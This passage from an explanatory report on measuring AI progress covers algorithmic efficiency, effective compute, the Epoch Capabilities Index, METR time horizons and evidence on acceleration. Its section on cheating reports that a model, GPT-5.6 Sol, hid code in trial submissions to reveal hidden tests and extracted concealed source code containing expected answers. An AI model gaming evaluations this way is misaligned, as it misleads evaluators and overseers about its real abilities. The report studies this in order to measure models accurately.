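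Better data also complicates the estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, are almost six years apart. A gain of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are similar. Ho thinks better training data explains most of the difference, following an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter text heavily, generate more of it with other models and pay specialist firms for examples. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held the data and model size fixed and found a gain of only about 1.6× a year. A figure near that is the better measure of how fast mathematics and engineering improve, but forecasts of AI ability should count the data as well.

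Estimates also differ in which stages of a model's training and use they include. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, get much of their ability from post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Ho and a colleague put the gain from the first such models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. An estimate limited to pre-training leaves out this gain. But a reasoning model also uses more compute for every answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has only moved to inference.

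*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates: Epoch AI's for training, the 3× a year from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply that compute needs halve every six to eight months. The match may well be a coincidence, since the first concerns training on text, the second concerns the price of running models, and the third is a guess. Ho's own best guess, which includes data and post-training, is 10× a year with an 80% interval of 2–50×, though he says he might give a different number on another day.

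### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 language-model estimate. They removed well-known improvements from a modern model, retrained it and measured how much efficiency it lost. At small scale, everything they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

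The team then trained an old design and a new one at several sizes. The old one was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, and the new one was the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. With 10^15 FLOP of training compute, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times more compute, it was 26 times as efficient. If both trends continue up to 10^23 FLOP, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. The team took 10^23 FLOP as the frontier, although the largest runs use far more.

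A fuller accounting gives a smaller total. According to Tadepalli's summary, the team could explain a 6,930-fold gain over the eleven years, or 2.2× a year. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, nearly all of it from the move to the Transformer and the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. All the other improvements together multiplied efficiency by 2.6, or about 9% a year.

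If this is right, much of what researchers recorded as a steady stream of inventions was the growing benefit of two inventions as training runs got bigger. It would also mean that efficiency gains depend on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues read the results as a gain of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier, so a developer whose compute stopped growing could not count on the faster rate. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

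C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A overtakes T, further improvement does nothing until someone buys more compute.

The direction of the finding is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The team trained its models with at most 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs with less than 10^17, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolated by a factor of 100,000 or more in compute. The experiments also leave out post-training, and the estimate for better data comes from other work. Epoch AI points out that models improved considerably in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

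Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers were paying for large runs. If compute stopped growing, the same researchers might look for, and find, methods that work well on small runs. GPT-2 gives this some support, because it is tiny by present standards and the time needed to match it has still fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

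### From efficiency to effective compute

The growth of effective compute is the yearly growth of physical compute times the yearly gain in efficiency. With the 5× a year of the largest language models and an efficiency gain of 3× a year,

5 × 3 = 15

so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln 15, or 3.1, compared with 5.2 for physical compute alone. After three years a developer would have 125 times the physical compute, methods 27 times as efficient and about 3,400 times the effective compute. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

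| Growth of training compute | Gain in efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 3.1 months |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 2.4 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50× | 2.1 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 4.1 months |
| None | 3× | 3× | 7.6 months |
| None | 1.5× | 1.5× | 20.5 months |

While training compute grows quickly, raising the estimate of efficiency gains from 3× to 10× a year shortens the doubling time by only a month. The choice of estimate matters far more if spending on hardware reaches its limits. The last two rows assume that training runs stop getting larger. In the first, efficiency keeps improving at 3× a year regardless of scale. The second uses the slower rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for small models, and progress takes almost three times as long.

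The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much past progress came from better methods. By the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, better methods added 0.30 points a year to the ability of leading models, and more compute added about 0.27. With the older figure of 3× a year, the share due to better methods drops from about half to 40%. If part of the gain from better methods appears only because training runs grew, progress can't be divided exactly between methods and compute, because neither the Transformer nor the extra compute would have achieved as much alone.

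Every row of the table assumes constant yearly factors, whereas in an intelligence explosion they would keep rising. The published estimates rise from 1.7× for AlexNet to 3× for language models and 6× or more since 2023, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years. But the later estimates also count post-training and better data, which the earlier ones mostly left out, so the rise cannot show whether efficiency is improving faster than before.

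## How can the abilities of AI systems be compared across decades?

Computation can be compared across decades because a floating-point operation meant the same thing in 1956 as in 2026. Ability has no such unit, so researchers have to construct one from test results, and most tests are informative only for a short time. At first every system fails, and later the best systems all score near the maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years.

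### Tests that start too hard and end too easy

Chess has the longest usable record, because chess ratings have no maximum. Under the Elo system, which American tournaments adopted in 1960, a player's rating depends on results against other rated players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points in a match, and one rated 400 points above should take about 91%. Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered human tournaments in 1967 and earned a rating of about 1400, the level of a modest club player. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, while the best programs now have ratings above 3500.

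Those last ratings come from games between chess programs, because a human champion would score only a few per cent against them. The human and machine rating scales have therefore diverged, so the 600-point gap is approximate. The record covers almost sixty years, but only for chess.

The annual ImageNet contest in image recognition had a best possible score, an error rate of zero. A program got five guesses at what each photograph showed, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The best entry had an error rate of 28% in 2010. AlexNet cut this to about 15% in 2012, and by 2015 the winner was below 4%, better than the roughly 5% of a person who had practised the task. The contest ended in 2017 with the error rate near 2%.

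A record like this does not help predict other abilities. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody in 2013 could have predicted from speech-recognition scores that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

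FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from almost entirely unsolved to almost entirely solved in about fourteen months. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of that name. Epoch AI had corrected errors in the problem set between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could explain only part of the rise. The test also can't be used to compare much earlier models, such as GPT-2 and its predecessor, which would both have scored zero even though GPT-2 was far better.

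### Joining many tests into one scale

Ho and colleagues built the index behind the sixfold efficiency estimate to get round this problem, and Epoch AI now maintains a version of it as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

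P is a model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Elo ratings work on the same principle, with another player in place of the benchmark.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability grows. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

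To get from scores to abilities, one turns the formula round:

C − D = ln(P / (1 − P)) / α

Take three imaginary models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

The scale needs a starting point, so we set the middle model's ability at 130. It scores 88% on the easy test, which means its ability is 20 points above that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 110. The old model scores 27% on the same test, which means its ability is 10 points below the difficulty, at 100. The middle model scores 12% on the hard test, so its ability is 20 points below that test's difficulty, which is therefore 150. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, which means its ability equals the difficulty, 150. The new model is therefore 50 points above the old model,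 though the two never took the same test.

Giving both tests to both models would have added little information. The formula predicts that the old model would score under 1% on the hard test and the new one 98% on the easy test. Near the ends of the range, tiny errors in a score greatly change the estimated ability. Moving from 98% to 99% would raise the new model's estimate by 7 points, compared with only 0.4 points for a move from 50% to 51%.

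Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a program adjusts all the unknowns together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all the possible pairings. They gave the program no release dates or compute figures, so any upward trend comes from the scores themselves. Epoch AI's *Overview* put the number of benchmarks at 41 in June 2026. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where the curve is informative.

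The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Readers can convert these numbers back into expected test scores. On a test with a difficulty of 150, GPT-5 should get 50%. GPT-6 Astra should get about 80% if the test has the same slope as WeirdML and 97% if it has the same slope as ARC-AGI.

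### Errors in the index

The formula treats ability as a single number. Ho and colleagues concede that this is wrong, but they chose it because it was the simplest thing to try. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounts for about 81% of the variation between models.

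People fit the scale much less well. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. No single ranking can represent both. An ECI of 167 therefore shows where a system ranks among AI models but doesn't convert into a level of human intelligence.

New benchmarks cause a different error. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and the method tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think this happened with the hardest tests in their data. Estimates of the leading models' abilities depend most on those tests, because these models have saturated the easier ones.

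Some of the data come from outside sources that tested models with different software and instructions. Smaller models also have fewer scores, because Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models. Epoch AI describes the method as "just an early attempt" and lists better matched test conditions among the needed improvements.

It is also hard to say what a one-point difference on the scale means in practice. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as a yardstick. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 is. This helps people who have used those models, but it doesn't show what a system far above GPT-5 could do. The scale would have to be linked to real tasks to show that.

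### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities in a familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

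METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. A model then attempts each task several times with software tools, six times in current tests and about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve to the results:

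P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(H / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, P is the model's chance of success, H is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply P falls each time t doubles. This has the same form as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Putting both points into the formula gives β ≈ 0.56. The resulting curve predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

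A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives some of the levels that METR has reported.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
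|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are those METR (2026) published in January, using an enlarged set of tasks known as Time Horizon 1.1. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had modestly inflated the figures for recent models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, which means the scale had begun to saturate even though it was designed to avoid this.

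METR published a revision on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

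METR's scale and the index agree reasonably well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's original data to find a conversion from ability to time horizon, then tested it on the others, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. By this conversion, the horizon should lengthen about 48-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's measurements imply a 26-fold increase on its original tasks and a 61-fold increase on the enlarged set. The agreement is evidence that both scales measure something real, but they share some weaknesses, including a heavy reliance on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

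### Long tasks and uneven steps

The difference between 26-fold and 61-fold comes mostly from the choice of tasks. When METR updated to Time Horizon 1.1, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%, though neither model had changed. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but its comparisons suggest that this had little effect.

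Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. This partly explains why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. Long tasks are expensive because METR has to pay a skilled person for every working day that a task takes.

The measured horizon can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, describes agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task) building a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications. Either would take one person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons suggested. According to the essay, METR's evaluators probably can't write similar software tasks fast enough to keep up.

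Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to vary with task length. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The 17-fold rise in horizon from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet crosses most of the two-to-30-minute range, so it reflects less improvement than a 17-fold rise from one hour to 17 hours would.

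Fithian doesn't recommend abandoning the measure. The study provides corrected estimates that predict results better, and diagnostic charts that readers can check before trusting a horizon.

### Cheating and leaked answers

A fitted curve is only as accurate as the record of successes and failures it is fitted to. In June 2026, METR began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its task set. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

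METR found that the horizon depends heavily on how it treats attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds without cheating in 40% of its attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those attempts and 60% if they accept them. The 50% horizon is then below, at or above 16 hours, respectively. If the model's success rate fell as gradually with task length as GPT-5's does, the longest of these horizons would be about 2.7 times the shortest.

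Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards an ability the test wasn't meant to measure. Discarding attempts that involve cheating may leave mostly the easier tasks. METR adds that its own prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

Contamination produces a similar error without any misbehaviour during the test. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into the training data, a model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out, and the ECI formula would treat the higher score as higher ability. Using many benchmarks limits the damage from one leak, but a leak that affects many models at once can make a test look easier than it is. Both organisations keep some questions private to reduce the risk. METR will test a model on its private tasks only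 through a service that stores none of the data. This prevents direct copying of the answers, but developers can still train their models on similar tasks, which may raise scores more than it raises ability elsewhere.

### From test scores to useful work

METR needs tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and possible to score automatically, but much real work has none of these properties. The original time-horizon study rated tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any of the tasks seem to require working with another person.

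METR's researchers have raised much of this themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that models with strong results still could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much weaker on problems that required strategic judgement.

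The November tasks showed the same contrast. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR had already moved towards such tasks in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

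Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model, and as far as anyone knows the ECI ranked the models correctly, but none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on a much larger body of real work, estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A 50% horizon for this work would therefore be at most a few hours, compared with the 16 hours or more that METR had measured in the spring. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

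In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and nine minutes for Google's. He finds that the horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

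METR's partial answer is that the people it times come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, and so take longer than someone who knows the project. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times. Some of that may come from his method, since he infers the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them. His comparison is convincing about the direction of the gap but much less convincing about its size.

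METR also replies that a horizon applies only to the kinds of task it was measured on. In a separate study of other fields, its researchers found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and they expect horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. This reply supports the trend better than the levels. If the trend is similar everywhere, fields with shorter horizons will reach the levels of those with longer ones after a delay, but a 16-hour horizon in programming does not indicate the horizon in another occupation.

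### How far back the scales reach

METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019. To measure such a weak model, the researchers had to write 66 tasks that took software developers between one and 30 seconds. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could not use the newer testing tools without major changes, so METR joins their old values to the new series. Ho and colleagues list example models for their index, the earliest of which date from 2023. Adding much older models would be difficult, because each model needs several scores in the middle of the range, and on most of today's benchmarks GPT-2 could answer correctly only by guessing.

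Measuring how well models predict text could extend comparisons to earlier systems. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a lower figure is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure. It doesn't rely on a set of questions that models can come to answer almost perfectly, and the 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models had already used a measure of this kind on models going back to 2012.

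Zvi supports publishing the figures but raises two objections. First, they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so comparisons between families of models are unreliable. Second, perplexity covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, though almost three years of large gains in reasoning and programming separate them, so perplexity would not have captured most of the progress in that period.

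None of these scales can measure Mac Hack, Deep Blue or AlexNet, because a chess program cannot attempt a programming task and an image classifier cannot predict the next word. Anyone who claims that AI ability has grown for sixty years has to combine separate records: chess since the 1960s, image classification since 2010, and general language tasks since 2019. Chess rating points cannot be converted into percentage points on ImageNet or minutes of programming, so the combined record cannot give a growth rate for general ability before language models.

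## Has AI progress sped up?

Whether AI progress sped up between September 2024 and September 2026 depends on the scale. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the ECI scores of the reasoning models that had the highest score when they were released. The table converts three points on that line into two other scales. The task lengths start from GPT-5's time horizon of 3.6 hours and use Epoch AI's rule of thumb that, when the index launched, five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The last column comes from putting ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope into the ECI formula.

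| Date | ECI | Length of task | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137.3 | 37 minutes | 15% |
| September 2025 | 151.4 | 4.3 hours | 78% |
| September 2026 | 165.6 | 31 hours | 99% |

The three columns describe the same models but show different trends. The index rises by 14 points each year. Task length grows by less than four hours in the first year and by more than 26 in the second, so progress seems to speed up. The ARC-AGI score rises by 63 percentage points in the first year and by 21 in the second, so progress seems to slow down.

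Whether a rising curve appears to accelerate depends on how its axis is scaled, so a claim of acceleration needs a unit that means something on its own, such as an hour of work, a dollar or a FLOP. A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no such meaning. Epoch AI considers the size of a slope on the index meaningless and only changes in slope informative. Even those changes are informative only if a point represents as much progress at 150 as at 130.

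Even with a meaningful unit, progress can be measured by the hours gained or by the number of doublings. In the table, task length grows about sevenfold in both years, doubling roughly every four months. This is ordinary exponential growth with a steady doubling time, whereas an intelligence explosion would require the doubling time to fall.

### The change in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series. They checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

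The study found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as steeply. The time horizon is measured as a logarithm, so a steeper line there means a shorter but still constant doubling time. On any single measure, several curves that keep bending upward also predicted well. A gently bending curve and a straight line are almost the same over six months, so the test doesn't settle the shape of growth.

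WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect.

The other three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt many tasks and strengthening whatever led to success. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check. The speed-up may not extend to all checkable tasks either, because WeirdML is also a programming test with automatic scoring.

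Estimates of the speed-up are fairly close. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the leading reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year and the leading non-reasoning models gained 6. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI extends the index back to December 2021 and finds gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it also reports a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's series, starting in October 2024.

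The scores make the role of reasoning models less clear. Among non-reasoning models, the top score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a year of little change with a year almost as fast as the later trend. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so measurement error may explain part of the first year's small gain. But if the figures are roughly right, progress in non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024, so reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation.

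### Hours and dollars

Doubling times for METR's time horizon support the same conclusion. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports them for three periods, using both the original tasks and the enlarged set.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

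The enlarged task set makes recent progress look faster, mainly because it lowers the estimates for GPT-4 and raises those for GPT-5. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is distributed slightly differently. But the doubling time also gets shorter on the original tasks, so the choice of tasks did not create the acceleration.

The doubling times get shorter down each column, but this isn't good evidence of a continuing speedup, because the periods overlap. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months after that. The average doubling time would fall from about 5 months for 2019–2025 to 3.7 months since 2023 and 3 months since 2024, even though the growth rate had changed only once.

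The scale may also explain part of the drop. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the leading models crossed most of the range of task lengths that Fithian found unusually easy to cross. But progress stayed fast after that, with the horizon doubling about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to the 5.3 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

By mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months. The increase from 89 days doesn't show a slowdown, because METR had since lowered its values for recent models and the institute used the 80% horizon.

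METR's measurements from 2026 suggest that progress has not returned to its old pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in the spring. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time would have given about nine hours by early April, and an 89-day doubling time about 15. Since 16 hours is a lower limit, the doubling time could also have fallen below 89 days. METR measures some models late and skips others, which makes it harder to tell whether it did.

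Revenue doubling times did keep shrinking. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026, which means it doubled about every seven, five and four months. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic 10×, so as Anthropic's share rises, the total grows faster even if neither company speeds up. This kind of acceleration stops once the total grows as fast as Anthropic, which at 10× a year would mean doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic's revenue did grow at an annualised rate of 81× in the first quarter of 2026, but Todd doubts that this can last, because there isn't enough compute to serve so many customers.

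### Possible causes

Epoch AI notes that within a few months in 2024, developers used more inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and released models that write out their reasoning. These changes came too close together for a statistical test to separate their effects, but the possible causes lead to different expectations for 2026.

In the public index, the pace hardly changed in 2026. The top score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model in Epoch AI's data up to 1 September beat Claude Fable 5's score. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. The line fitted to earlier models projected 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171.

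Reinforcement learning could have raised the pace in two ways. Most of the gain may have come from scaling it up from a very small base. In that case, progress should slow once it takes a large share of the training budget, because a company can easily multiply a small expense by ten but not a large one. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may be a better way to turn compute into ability, in which case the faster pace should last. It had lasted as of September 2026, which favours the second explanation, though a slowdown may still come.

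Higher spending on training is a weaker explanation for the change in 2024, because training compute had already been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. Spending could explain why an individual model jumps ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. Todd thinks this was probably a fluke or due to an unusually large training run, and notes that the model cost about five times as much as its predecessor. If so, the next models should have fallen back towards the trend. Outside estimates put Mythos about on trend on Epoch AI's scale, and Claude Fable 5 came within a point of the trend line in June.

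Better tools for building models, including AI assistants, would speed up progress. Todd considers a 1.6× gain in researchers' productivity more realistic than the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos. Because research also needs compute, he estimates that overall progress would be only about 1.2× as fast. That is too little to explain a doubling of the pace, and the assistants of 2024 were much weaker. But a 1.2× speedup in 2026 would be hard to detect, because it would raise progress from 14 points a year to about 17, and three points is roughly the uncertainty in a single leading model's score.

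In a feedback loop, each generation of AI would speed up work on the next, so the pace of progress would keep rising. The public index shows no such rise in 2026, though it leaves out models that companies use only internally. Globaia reports that METR found a higher benchmark trend at Anthropic than the company had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

Todd also watches the price of renting chips. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips lags behind, each chip can do more valuable work, so its rental price should rise. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months. The popularity of Anthropic's coding tools could explain the increase equally well.

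Growth in time horizons could also speed up without any feedback loop. Many researchers expect that once a model can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks of work, it will soon manage several months. Doubling times on METR's scale would then shrink even if research went no faster. A reader of Todd's essay objected that junior programmers who can complete a task that takes several weeks still can't direct a project that takes several years. If so, long tasks require skills that aren't learned from shorter ones.

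### One increase or many

The public data favour a constant doubling time, but they don't firmly exclude one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling, and a smaller reduction would be undetectable. If five ECI points are worth one doubling and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, growth of 29 points over two years, roughly what the index recorded, would divide into about 12 points in the first year and 17 in the second. The actual rates before and after GPT-5 were nearly equal, but errors of about three points in individual scores make that comparison uncertain.

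New releases will extend the test, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch AI's line projects a score of about 168 for a leading model released then, with a 90% interval of 165 to 174. A single score above that interval could be an outlier like Mythos, so it would take several in a row to show a second change of pace.

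The speedup in 2024 was probably real, at least for programming and mathematics. It means AI will reach any given level on these measures sooner. But a single speedup is very weak evidence that doubling times will keep shrinking, since a new training method can raise the growth rate once and leave growth exponential at the faster rate. Growth in computing power sped up in the 1940s and again in the 1980s without starting a runaway process. For AI ability, the public record contains one speedup, followed by about two years at a nearly constant pace.

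## Do long-run growth curves point to a singularity?

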